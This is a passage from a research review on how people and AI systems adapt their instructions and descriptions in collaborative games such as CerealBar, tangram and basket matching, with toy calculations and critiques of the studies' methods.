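Effenberger and colleagues say the contrast with reference games arises because one instruction can carry several goals, while a tangram description identifies only one figure. As followers improve, instructors can ask for the same thing more briefly or ask for more at once, and in CerealBar they mostly asked for more. Effenberger and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis in their slides.

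The following toy calculation is not theirs, but it shows why a follower's skill could matter. Suppose the follower understands each goal with probability q, and one misunderstanding spoils the whole instruction. The instructor then has to send one further instruction to put things right, which achieves no goal of its own. An instruction with one goal succeeds with probability q and requires 1 + (1 − q) = 2 − q instructions on average, including the repairs. The number of goals achieved per instruction is therefore

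q / (2 − q)

An instruction with two goals succeeds only if the follower understands both, which has probability q². It then achieves two goals, so the number per instruction is

2q² / (2 − q²)

The second expression is larger than the first when q² − 4q + 2 < 0, which requires q to be above 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Similarly, three goals yield 3q³ / (2 − q³) per instruction, which is more than two goals yield when q is above √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

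| Chance of understanding each goal (q) | One goal | Two goals | Three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.36 | 1.72 |

The instructor does best to ask for one goal at a time when the follower understands half of the goals. When the follower understands 90%, an instruction with three goals achieves about twice as much as an instruction with one.

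This result depends heavily on the assumption that one misunderstanding makes the whole instruction fail. If a follower who misses one goal still achieves the other, two goals yield 2q / (2 − q²) per instruction. This is more than a single goal yields at any value of q, so an instructor should combine goals even for a poor follower. CerealBar falls between these two cases. A wrong card holds up the whole set, but a follower who only misses the second card has still collected the first.

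The result also depends on counting instructions rather than words. Suppose that a two-goal instruction takes twice as many words as a one-goal instruction, and that a repair takes as many as a one-goal instruction. For each one-goal instruction's worth of words, two-goal instructions then achieve 2q² / (3 − q²) goals, which is less than the q / (2 − q) achieved by one-goal instructions unless the follower never makes a mistake. Combining goals is therefore worthwhile only if it saves something besides words.

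It is not obvious what longer instructions save in CerealBar, since sending additional instructions uses no steps. They may save time, because followers have only 15 seconds per turn and must mark each instruction as finished before they can read the next. A follower who knows where to go after the first card may also take a better route to it. Or people may find it easier to describe a route all at once. Effenberger and colleagues did not test these possibilities.

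Followers may also have been good enough for two goals from the start. In the first group, 7.9% of card events were deselections. If each one corrected a wrong selection, players selected the right card more than 90% of the time. The true value of q must be lower, because this figure leaves out missed cards and uncorrected mistakes, but it would have to be much lower to fall below 0.59. Distance may have been a tighter limit than understanding. Even by the shortest route, a follower needed about six or more steps per card, so a ten-step turn allowed one card or perhaps two.

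Improving an AI follower's skill was not enough on its own to lead people to combine goals in one instruction. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) raised a follower's accuracy from 67% to 82%, but instructions stayed at about 8.6 tokens and the share asking for several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%.

### Did the players change, or did the weaker ones leave?

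The average instruction could have become longer even if nobody changed how they wrote, because the early groups include weak players whom the later groups leave out. After the first 367 games, Suhr and colleagues split the players into a junior and a senior pool. Those who had done well joined the senior pool, and the others could ask to move up once they had played both roles, scored at least a point and shown they followed the rules. Effenberger and colleagues excluded all games from the junior pool so that newcomers would not obscure experienced players' conventions.

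This matters because strong and weak pairs wrote differently from the beginning. In the first group, the average branching factor was 0.915 in games that scored one point and 1.02 in games that scored 16. That gap is larger than the rise from 0.934 to 1.00 over the whole period. Sentence structure also changed more among the lower-scoring half of games than among the higher-scoring half. Either weak players learning or the weakest of them leaving could explain this. Comparing the same people's early and late instructions would help distinguish these explanations, but Effenberger and colleagues report only averages for the community.

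These averages could also hide shortening within pairs. A typical game lasted less than 19 minutes, and players usually then moved on to other partners. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found that tangram directors returned to long descriptions when they met a new partner. If CerealBar instructors did the same, their instructions could have become shorter during each game while the average for whole games went up.

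The players had also gained their experience in two short bursts. Collecting all 1,202 games took four months, but the 795 in the analysis date from 27 January to 17 April 2019. The first five groups took just over a week, the sixth includes a pause of about ten weeks, and the last four took less than a day and a half. Effenberger and colleagues found that the pause had no significant effect on who played or how well. That is reassuring about the scores, but people may still have come back with different writing habits.

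Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The increases in tree width (p = 0.048) and references to buildings (p = 0.044) are barely statistically significant, and the second is significant only in a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. Effenberger and colleagues tested many features of the language, so a few would probably pass at this level even if nothing had changed. The increase in instruction length and the fall in wasted steps are much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for both), although the selection of players could have contributed to them.

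Finally, nobody varied the followers' skill on purpose. Instructors were gaining experience at the same time, and could have written longer instructions because they had become better planners. *CB2* comes closest to an experiment. It randomly assigned instructors to a person or a much weaker AI follower without telling them which. Instructors averaged 11.7 tokens per instruction with people and 9.6 with the AI. So the follower affects instruction length, though this could be because instructors recognised a machine and simplified their language for it.

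### Another card game, with fewer words

Experience had a different effect in the Cards corpus, a collection of 1,266 games that Potts (2012) describes in *Goal-driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus*. Two players explore a maze with a 52-card deck scattered through it. Together, they have to gather six consecutive cards of one suit, such as the eight to the king of clubs. Each player can hold only three cards and usually sees only cards within three squares. They can write to each other as much as they like, but they have a limited number of moves.

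*Modeling Expert Effects and Common Ground Using Questions Under Discussion* (Djalali, Clausen and colleagues, 2011) compared novices with experts in 324 of these games, counting people as experts from their second game onwards. Games with two novices averaged 329 words, those with a novice and an expert averaged 190, and those with two experts averaged 113.

Each game has one overall goal, but many pairs never reached it, so this may not show a large fall in effort per goal. Potts notes that only 35% of games ended in a win, even excluding the versions of the maze that could be impossible to solve. Experts also didn't reliably finish in fewer moves, because they often settled on a sequence of cards too early and then had to search longer for it. Djalali and colleagues write that experts sent shorter messages as well as fewer, but they illustrate this with one game and do not give average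 message lengths for novices and experts.

Much of the shortening of messages in the Cards game seems to have come from experts leaving out topics they no longer needed to discuss. Effenberger and colleagues suggest that the messages may shorten because the number of goals is fixed, which fits their account of CerealBar. Djalali and colleagues ranked the topics on seven levels, from how the game works (level 1) through which suit to collect (level 4) to whether the pair has a winning sequence (level 7). Judging by the first topic each player raised, experts started about half a level further along than novices. In one game between an expert and a novice, the expert asked which suit they were looking for while the novice wrote "im so confused". CerealBar players had no such conversations to cut, because they had to complete a tutorial and a quiz before their first game and followers could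 not write back.

Cards players could also use names for places. Potts lists answers to "Where are you?" that mention "the C room" and "the sideways C", named after the shapes of the walls. The corpus has only four mazes, and 977 of the 1,266 games use the same one, so a regular player could reuse such a name in another game, even with a different partner.

Cards players used fewer words overall but still combined goals. In one game between experts that Djalali and colleagues print in full, a player holding the three, five and six of hearts asks for the four and two other cards next to them in the sequence: "can u find 4H, and other 2 cards". The partner replies "ok" and comes back with the four, seven and eight.

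## Machines that learn instructions by playing with people

In the card games described so far, both players were people, so each could count on a partner who understood ordinary English. Suhr and colleagues had recorded their CerealBar games to train a machine to play the follower, and by 2024 researchers had built several systems that kept learning from the people they played with. When such a human-AI pair improves, the person may have learned to work with the machine, the machine may have learned from the person, or both.

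### The first CerealBar follower

Suhr and colleagues trained a neural network on 960 of the recorded games. For each instruction, the network first estimated four maps: places to pass through, cards to select, cards to avoid and blocked positions. It then used these maps to choose its steps. Unlike a human follower, it received the whole landscape as input. It also stopped learning after training, so only the instructor could adapt in live games.

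Suhr and colleagues replayed recorded games with the network in the follower's place. It scored 0.62 points per game, compared with 6.66 for a program that repeated the original follower's moves. In live games with human instructors, the same network scored 6.2 points. The live players may have been better than those in the recordings, since pairs of people tested at the same time scored 12.7. But much of the tenfold difference is probably because a live instructor can respond to the network's mistakes. Recorded instructions don't change, so after the network selects one wrong card, the later instructions may describe a situation that no longer exists. In one set of replayed games, such errors made 82% of the instructions impossible to follow.

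Live instructors also used simpler language with the network than with people, with 8.5 tokens per instruction instead of 12.3 and 578 different words instead of 1,037. The smaller vocabulary is partly an effect of shorter games, which contain less text. Nobody told the instructors which kind of partner they had, but they said it was easy to tell and that the network was frustrating to work with. At least one of them used the network's view of the whole landscape and wrote instructions that simply named cards.

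Instructors could also adapt by fetching cards themselves. Fetching a nearby card may be quicker than explaining it if the card is hard to describe, while a distant card that is easy to describe is a good one to leave to the follower. Suhr and colleagues designed the game to allow this choice, but they did not report how instructors divided the work.

### Learning from what followers do

Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) reversed the roles in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*. A fixed planning program chose the next cards and the shortest routes to them. A language model turned the follower's part of the plan into an instruction, and a person carried it out. The model was built from part of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and was first trained on 7,147 examples from games between people.

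After each instruction, the person saw their own route from above, but not the plan. They then answered two yes-or-no questions. Had they followed every part of the instruction and found everything correct? Was it grammatical and well written? Kojima and colleagues turned the answers into training examples using three rules:

- If either answer was no, the instruction became a bad example for the plan.
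- If both answers were yes, it became a good example for the route the person had actually taken.
- If both answers were yes and the person had also followed the plan, it became a good example for the plan as well.

Suppose the plan is to collect a red square, but the model writes "get the green stars". A person who collects the green stars will answer yes to both questions. The instruction failed to convey the plan, but it is a good way to ask for green stars, so the second rule saves it as an instruction for collecting them.

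Between rounds, Kojima and colleagues retrained the model on all the examples so far. Each example pushes the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

c · y · ∇ log P(x | s, p)

Here x is the instruction, s is the situation, and p is the plan or route. The label y is +1 for a good example and −1 for a bad one, and ∇ log P is the direction of change that makes the instruction more probable. The factor c is 1 for good examples and, for bad ones, the instruction's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A bad example therefore loses influence as the model becomes less likely to repeat it. Without this factor, bad examples would dominate the training, because the logarithm has no lower limit.

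Over 14 rounds of about 100 games each, the share of instructions that people carried out as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. The average score rose from 4.5 to 10.4. Plans with three cards remained difficult, although their success rate rose from 1.6% to 32.9%.

The model's instructions got shorter and its vocabulary shrank, but probably not for the same reasons as with tangram directors. The model kept no record of individual followers, so it could not shorten a phrase because a particular person had understood it before. Kojima and colleagues suggest instead that the model was learning more and more from its own sentences, which reinforced the words it already used most. The training signal may also have rewarded detail too little. If an instruction leaves out a landmark, a willing follower can look around until they find the card, and the result still counts as a success.

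Missing detail accounted for 8 of 100 faulty instructions sampled from the first round and 26 of 100 from the last. But the share of all instructions that were faulty fell from 68.5% to 26.8%, so those with missing detail rose only from about 5.5% to 7% of all instructions. By the same calculation, every other type of error became rarer. The model may still have cut some words by leaving more work to the follower, which does not reduce their joint effort.

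### Learning from live feedback

Suhr and Artzi returned people to the instructor's role and gave them approval and disapproval buttons they could press while the follower moved. Each approval counted as +1 and each disapproval as −1. To allow for reaction time, the researchers shifted each press 0.2 seconds earlier and credited it to the step the follower was taking then. If a step received several presses, they used only the sign of the sum.

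People often wait to see where a follower is heading before they react, which left more than a third of steps without feedback. Each of these steps took the value of the next step with feedback, if one came within eight steps. This raised the share of steps with a value from 63% to 82%. The network then became more likely to repeat approved steps and less likely to repeat the others, by a rule much like the one described above for instructions.

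A second experiment tested which parts of this signal mattered. A version that did not pass values back to earlier steps learned only slightly more slowly and soon caught up. A version that ignored disapproval fell behind, reaching 76.8% accuracy in the fourth round compared with 81.0% for the full method.

The main experiment ran for eleven rounds and 3,368 games. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, and the average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3. Instructions stayed the same length, but their content changed. The share asking for exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while the share mentioning an object such as a tree or pond fell from 17.9% to 13.5%. Instructors also left more of the walking to the follower. For each set of cards, the instructor's steps fell from 10.0 to 8.9 and the follower's rose from 14.8 to 15.3.

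People therefore delegated a little more as the follower improved, but still only one card at a time. Suhr and Artzi suggest that asking for several cards at once remained risky because someone has to go back and deselect a wrong card. The toy calculation for human followers would favour combining goals at 82% accuracy, but it assumes that a follower handles each part of a long instruction as well as a short one, which may not have been true of this network.

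### Telling the machine what words mean

CerealBar players could approve or disapprove of what the machine did, but they could not tell it what a word meant. In *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016), 100 people played a game called SHRDLURN with a computer that began with no vocabulary. Players rearranged coloured blocks by typing commands in any language they liked. The computer listed possible results, the player scrolled to the right one, and the computer adjusted its guesses about what the words meant. Twenty-two players never taught it a real language and finished mostly by scrolling.

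Many of the others became terser and more consistent. "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red", and one player used "the" in each of their first 20 commands and in none of the last 75. Tangram directors tended to drop whole phrases, whereas these players dropped small grammatical words. That makes sense because their partner had no English grammar, so those words didn't help it interpret the commands.

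The computer did better with consistent players when it reasoned about their choice of words, much as in RSA. In an example from the paper, the computer has just learned "remove red" and the player types "remove cyan". A simple learner gives removing red a probability of 0.6 and removing cyan only 0.2, because it has already linked "remove" with red. But a player who wanted to remove red would probably have typed "remove red" again. Taking this into account lowers the probability of removing red to 0.24 and raises that of removing cyan to 0.38. The extra reasoning raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.8% for the ten best players, but only from 33.3% to 33.8% for all 100, many of whom did not use words consistently.

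In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) then let people define words directly. Their system, Voxelurn, builds structures out of small cubes. It starts with a programming language of fewer than 100 rules, with commands such as "repeat 3 [add red top]". If it cannot interpret a command, or the user rejects all its interpretations, it prompts the user to define the command using ones it can already carry out. If the definition contains another unfamiliar command, the user defines that too.

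One user defined "add palm tree" as a brown trunk of height 3, a move to the top of the tree, and a command to add leaves there. Each of these had its own definition, built up from the original programming language. Like "C shape" in the tower game, "add palm tree" is a procedural abstraction, but here the user states the meaning, so the partner does not have to infer it. The system also generalises from definitions. From "add red top times 3", it can work out a rule that accepts other colours, directions and numbers.

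All users shared one language, so anyone could use a new definition. Whenever someone used one, its author received a citation. Wang and colleagues paid bonuses to the most cited authors and displayed popular definitions on a leaderboard. The system also learned whose definitions each user tended to accept, and used this to rank its interpretations. Users could not redefine the original commands, because when the researchers had allowed that, words like "red" acquired several meanings and the ambiguity spread uncontrollably.

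Over three days, 42 people built 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions. User-made language accounted for 72.9% of all the commands they accepted, and for 85.9% of the last 10,000. These figures include shorthand, such as "l" for "select left", and people's use of their own definitions, so they do not measure how widely definitions spread between people. But the programs behind the commands grew longer relative to the commands, which suggests that people were naming larger sequences of steps as well as abbreviating. The bonuses gave people a reason to write definitions that others would use, a reason that partners in the tower game did not have.

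### Language models take over

Language models learn basic vocabulary during training, so researchers no longer need to teach it to them. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, started with IDEFICS2-8B, a small model that handles text and images and is much weaker than later ones. It played the matcher in a game with ten tangrams, in which a human director had up to 20 turns to get it to select three to five of them.

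The directors had no feedback buttons, so after each round of games a copy of the original model reread the conversations and judged from the director's later messages whether the director was satisfied with each choice. "Good" or a move to the next figure counted as positive, and a correction as negative. This can work because a model can often recognise an annoyed reply even when it cannot identify the tangram. Chen and colleagues then trained the matcher on the choices with positive feedback. Adding the choices with negative feedback did not help, although it had in CerealBar.

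Over six rounds, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%, while pairs of people succeeded every time. Directors' messages became shorter and less varied in the early rounds, and requests such as "Try again" became rarer. Messages later grew longer, but Chen and colleagues traced this to three unusual players. Feedback may be harder to use outside such a narrow task. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes feedback in real conversations with language models as useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

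Newer systems can also respond to one person's instructions immediately, rather than after a round of games with many people. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, teach a simulated racing car to drive. All of them gave demonstrations with a game controller, and half could also write instructions. A language model turned the instructions into a small program that set out, for example, how the car's speed should depend on the road ahead. The system then used the demonstrations to set the numbers in the program. It also showed the user an English summary of the car's strategy.

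Some users picked up variable names from this summary. One summary described the car slowing down near a sharp corner, which it labelled "border=1". The user then told the car to accelerate if the road was straight or the corner was not sharp, and added "(border<0.4)". The next program used exactly that threshold. In Voxelurn, the machine learned new words from people, but here a person learned a word from the machine and used it to give a more precise instruction. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many people did this, so the example shows only that it can happen.

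The cars got faster with each version that a user trained, which could be due to better instructions, better driving in the demonstrations, or both. Zhu and colleagues partly separated the two by retraining the cars on the same people's demonstrations without their instructions. These cars were slower, so the instructions contributed, but this does not show that people got better at writing them.

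### Which partner improved?

The simplest way to isolate human learning is to keep the machine fixed. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) does this with Midjourney, an image generator that stays the same while a user tries successive prompts, so any change in the prompts must come from the user. When the machine learns too, researchers need to compare combinations of old and new partners.

In three of the experiments above, the researchers retested their first model at the end, alongside the final one. Suhr and Artzi, for instance, randomly assigned players to one of the two models and did not tell them which they had. The table shows the share of instructions that the follower carried out correctly or, for Chen and colleagues, the share of successful games.

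| Experiment | First model at the start | First model at the end | Final model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | 44.8% | 45.1% | 79.4% |
| Suhr and Artzi | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 31% | 33% | 82% |

The first two columns show results for the same model, so any improvement between them comes from the players. The difference between the last two comes from the model. In Suhr and Artzi's experiment, players account for 3.7 of the 16.9 percentage points gained, or roughly a fifth. In the other two experiments, they account for almost none of the gain.

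These shares could still understate what people learned. Players may have learned habits that help with the final model but not the first, and retesting the first model cannot detect them. No test paired the final model with people who had not practised. If such newcomers had achieved 75% with Suhr and Artzi's final model, practice would be worth 8.6 points with that model, or half of the total gain. Both calculations would be correct, because the value of practice would depend on the model.

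Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of the improvement from a better image generator comes from the model itself and how much from people changing their prompts. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or to versions of the newer DALL-E 3, and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. Then they ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Rerunning the old prompts produced 51% of the improvement between the two models. The other 49% came from the different prompts that people wrote when using DALL-E 3.

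This method worked because the image generator processed each prompt with no memory of earlier ones. In CerealBar, replayed instructions soon stop matching the cards on the ground, as the 2019 test showed, so researchers would have to recruit newcomers and randomly assign each one to the first or the final model.

A measure of agreement between the partners cannot replace these comparisons if the machine supplies both sides of it. In Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues' *SIL* (2025), a robot that uses language models represents its own understanding of a task as one list of numbers, z_A, and the person's as another, z_H. The "belief alignment" score is

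ρ = ½(1 + cos(z_H, z_A)) · k_H · k_A

where k_H and k_A are levels of confidence between 0 and 1. Nwankwo and colleagues report a score of about 0.83 and describe the person and the robot as adapting to each other. But z_H is the robot's estimate of what the person has in mind, and z_A starts out as a copy of it with some random noise. The update rule also assumes that people revise their understanding more after a failure than after a success. The score could therefore rise even if the person had learned nothing. An independent test would be to ask people, before the robot moves, what they expect it to do.

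## People and language models playing the same matching games

Most of the AI players described so far learned between games, when researchers retrained them. A current language model can also adapt during a game, because it receives the whole conversation so far as input each time it writes. If a matcher understood "the ice skater" in the last round, the model could use that name again. To test whether models do this, researchers have had them play the same reference games that people play.

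The first results came from *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025), which ran games between AI players using five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The AI matchers chose the right figure only 10% to 30% of the time and barely improved over six rounds, while people improved from 78% to 96%. The AI directors' first descriptions nevertheless seemed mostly accurate.

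Newer models play the game much better. In 2026, two research teams compared human pairs, human-AI pairs and AI pairs (two copies of the same model). Both teams found that human-AI pairs did badly. AI pairs became almost perfect in one study but steadily worse in the other.

### GPT-5 and ten tangrams

Jones and colleagues ran their games in October 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, so it reasoned only briefly before answering. Each pair played 50 trials with the same ten tangrams, and each figure was the target five times. In each trial, the director sent one description, the matcher picked a figure without writing back, and both then saw the target and the choice. Partners swapped roles after every trial.

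The human players were undergraduates who did not know whether their partner was a person. Of the 168 who signed up, 59 did not finish, some because their partner disconnected. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus notes on how to format its answers.

| Pair | Accuracy, first and last block | Words per description | Lexical overlap with the previous block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
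| One person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | about 30 by the end | 0.23 → 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 | about twice the human figure by the end |

Each AI pair was two copies of the same model, but these pairs began no better than the human-AI pairs. They quickly learned to understand each other's descriptions and reached 86% by the second block. Their messages hardly got shorter.

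Part of the difference in lexical overlap arises because the Jaccard index penalises shortening. A human pair that cut its description from 20 words to 6 in four proportionally equal steps, without adding a new word, would score only about 0.74 (the fourth root of 6/20). The AI pairs' descriptions stayed the same length, so this did not lower their scores.

People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model sort the descriptions into analogies, such as "the ice skater", and geometric descriptions, which list shapes and their positions. Analogies made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs, 24% in human-AI pairs, and 5% in AI pairs, where most descriptions were geometric or mixed the two. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt, and they wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people.

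If the problem was only GPT-5's style, different instructions should fix it. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They tested this "humanlike" prompt on pairs of AIs and revised it until the descriptions looked like people's. They compared 39 human-AI pairs in which the model had the new prompt, 39 in which it had the old one, and 32 human pairs.

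With the new prompt, human-AI pairs wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, and 53% of their descriptions were now analogies. Their accuracy rose only slightly (p = 0.04), and both accuracy and lexical overlap stayed far below those of human pairs. AI pairs given the same prompt were brief, consistent and accurate, although Jones and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

Partners alternated roles, so GPT-5 was the matcher in half of the trials and had to interpret a person's descriptions. The prompt could change how GPT-5 wrote its own descriptions, but it had no obvious way of improving how well GPT-5 understood its partner's. Jones and colleagues report accuracy for whole pairs, so it is unclear which partner made more of the errors.

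Restyling the model changed people's impressions of it more than their results with it. Of those who played with the original version, 12% thought it was a person, compared with 59% for the restyled version and 84% for human partners. Players also rated the restyled version more helpful and adaptable than the original, but less so than a human partner.

### GPT-5.2 and twelve baskets

Zeng and colleagues used a game closer to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's original. The director saw photographs of twelve baskets in a certain order, and the matcher had to pick them out of eighteen and put them in the same order. Both could write as much as they liked. Pairs played four rounds with the same baskets in new orders, kept their roles throughout, and saw their results after each round. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

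The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of roles. Each change per round in the table is the slope of a line fitted to all four rounds.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in total words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person directs person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
| AI directs AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | no clear change |
| AI directs person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | no clear change |
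| Person directs AI | 22 | lowest of the four | no clear change | no clear change |

Pairs in which GPT-5.2 directed a person started slightly ahead of the human pairs, but their accuracy fell by about 46 points over the game, which would leave them at roughly 40% in the last round. People could evidently understand the model's descriptions at first, so the problem arose later in the game.

Zeng and colleagues point to two causes. After the first round, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher who understood the description would still put the basket in the wrong place. The model also kept changing its wording. Its descriptions became shorter, but the share of words repeated from the previous round fell, even for baskets the matcher had already identified correctly.

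In one game, a human matcher worked hard to tell two similar baskets apart and placed the target correctly in the first two rounds. In the third round, the model described the wrong basket. In the fourth, it described one that was already in place. When the matcher pointed this out, the model answered "got it" and told them to move that basket to the current position, which caused another error. Some matchers stopped asking questions after their first attempts failed.

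Pairs in which a person directed the model used many more words and turns than any other kind of pair, and their accuracy did not improve. One director called a basket by its "little feet", a phrase the model had introduced, but the model kept bringing up other details from earlier rounds, such as the red eyes. In a human pair, the matcher helped come up with the name "scary rodent", and both partners then kept it.

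Zeng and colleagues asked human players to rate their partners from 1 to 5 on qualities such as capability, helpfulness and adaptability. Average ratings were between 4.25 and 4.88 for human partners and between 2.12 and 3.18 for GPT-5.2. The lowest average came from people the model had directed, who were rating whether the collaboration had improved over time.

Some of the model's habits probably came from its instructions. Zeng and colleagues describe its constant requests for confirmation as needless, but they had told the director to encourage the matcher to confirm each basket. They had also required the matcher to prepare a question before every message, even when it saw only one plausible basket. The number of turns could not fall much, because the director had to describe one basket per message and wait for an answer. Twelve baskets therefore took at least 24 turns, and AI pairs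 used about 28 to 30 in every round.

### Why AI pairs improved in one study and declined in the other

The two games differed in many ways, so members of both teams ran another experiment to explain the conflicting results. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had AI pairs play five rounds of the basket game. They tested GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5, each with two kinds of prompt. One was similar to the prompt in the first basket study and included an instruction for the director to be "concise but informative". The other was based on the humanlike prompt and required descriptions of one or two words in later rounds. They ran ten games for each combination of model and prompt.

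| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues, first basket study | Zeng and colleagues, second basket study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 |
| Roles | alternating | fixed | fixed |
| Feedback | after every choice | after every round | after every round |
| Pictures from earlier rounds | kept | removed | kept |
| AI pairs' accuracy | 56% → 99% | 92% → 77% | high with both models and both prompts |

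Like the first basket study, the second used baskets, fixed roles and feedback only after each round, but accuracy stayed high even with the same model. So none of those features is enough to make AI pairs get worse.

The most likely cause is the model's limited memory of earlier rounds. In the first basket study, the model kept the text of those rounds but not the pictures, because Zeng and colleagues reasoned that a human player could no longer see them either. But a person remembers what the "scary rodent" looked like, whereas the model had only the words. The instructions for each new round also stated that the feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same baskets came back in a new order. Taken literally, this gave the model little reason to reuse a name.

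For the second study, the researchers kept a marked picture from each earlier round and told the players that the same baskets would return. They also gave the matcher a record of its earlier choices and a clearer view of the baskets it had already placed. They did not test these changes separately, so it is uncertain which prevented the decline.

Reasoning may matter as well. Zeng and colleagues had repeated the original basket game with GPT-5.2's reasoning set to low, medium and high. Accuracy across the three settings averaged 94.5% in both the first and the last round. However, they ran each setting only once or twice, and one misplaced basket changes a game's score by 8.3 points. Tentatively, either better memory or some reasoning seems to have been enough to stop AI pairs from getting worse.

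These results weaken the original conclusion that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". They also cast doubt on the steep fall in accuracy when the model directed people, since those games had the same missing pictures and misleading instruction. The second study had no human players, so it cannot show how much of that fall would remain if those problems were fixed.

With the milder prompt, AI pairs' messages stayed long, averaging 1,251 words per round with GPT-5.2 and 710 with GPT-5.5, or about 104 and 59 words per basket. The blunt prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76%. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 directors were using fewer than three words per basket, such as "tall cylinder", and every word came from the previous description. GPT-5.5 pairs made about three errors in 120 placements. GPT-5.2 pairs made about nine, which suggests that some of their short labels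 no longer identified a single basket.

GPT-5.5 directors with the blunt prompt used only about five words per basket, even in the first round. A label that short may work for another copy of the same model, but a person who sees the basket differently might need a longer description first.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models could shorten their descriptions but failed to infer from a general principle that they should. But the milder prompt also required the director to list the basket's distinctive features and the baskets it might be confused with before every message, and then to emphasise what set it apart. Making that list each time will tend to lead the director to write a full description. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts differed in more than the demand for brevity, so they cannot attribute the whole effect to that demand.

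### Whether shared wording depends on the partner

A good score doesn't prove that two players have built common ground. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) tested three earlier models in a game where partners work out which photographs they both have. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 points out of 18, fairly close to the human score of 16.6. But it did better when both players' correct answers happened to be the same, apparently because it copied its partner's guesses. It also used more than twice as many words as people and a fifth as many turns.

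High lexical overlap can be misleading too. Two copies of one model might describe a figure in the same words because they had the same training, even if they have never played together. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested for this by creating artificial pairs from recorded games. They matched a round from one pair with a round from another pair that described the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Both pairs had experience with the figure, but neither had played with the other. If shared wording depends on a pair's history, it should largely disappear in the artificial pairs.

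The human data came from 42 pairs who played a spoken tangram game with coloured pieces. Wang and colleagues adapted the game for 45 pairs of GPT-5 players at high reasoning effort. The matcher could ask questions, and partners swapped roles after each correct choice. The AI players saw a two-letter tag on every piece so that the matcher could report its choice, but neither partner could mention the tags in conversation. Wang and colleagues did not tell the AI players to be brief, because the human players had not been told to.

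People shortened their descriptions from 29 words the first time a piece was the target to 15 the second time. GPT-5's descriptions went from 72 words to 69.

To measure shared wording, Wang and colleagues grouped similar phrases, so that "the angular piece" and "angular shape" counted as the same. They then counted the turns that contained at least one phrase both partners had used. In real human pairs, about one turn in five did. In artificial human pairs, the odds that a turn contained one were about seven times lower. In AI pairs, an average of 97.9% of turns contained a shared phrase when the partners were real and 98.2% when they were artificial.

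The human result is strong evidence that people's shared wording depends on their partner. The AI result is harder to interpret, because a share of 98% leaves almost no room for real partners to score higher. Long messages alone can produce such a high share. Suppose that each word independently has a 5% chance of belonging to a shared phrase. A message of n words then contains at least one such word with probability

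1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 30% for a seven-word message, the average length of a human turn in these games, and 95% for a 59-word message, the average for GPT-5. A measure of how much of each message the partners shared could still separate real from artificial AI pairs. When Wang and colleagues counted shared phrases over the game, real AI pairs reused only modestly more than artificial ones in the middle rounds.

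The test shows that overlap between AI players is poor evidence of common ground, but not that AI players ignore their history. The GPT-5 pairs in Jones and colleagues' game must have used theirs, since they could not have gone from 56% to 99% on shared training alone.

Wang and colleagues also report that AI pairs became less successful in later rounds, where history should help most. The rules of their game probably explain this. After a wrong choice, the round continued until the matcher got it right, but the whole game ended as soon as a player mentioned a tag, so only the last round of a game could fail. The results fit this explanation, with 45 failed rounds in 45 games, all of which ended because a player mentioned a tag. Under these rules, failures would cluster at the end even if the players' understanding of the figures never got worse.

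### What goes wrong between people and models

The simplest explanation is that models face no penalty for long messages, so nothing pushed GPT-5 to shorten 56-word descriptions that worked. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models did form brief conventions after training that rewarded both success and short messages. But this explains only the length of the messages, because when Jones and colleagues fixed the length with a prompt, most of the accuracy gap between human-AI and human-human pairs remained.

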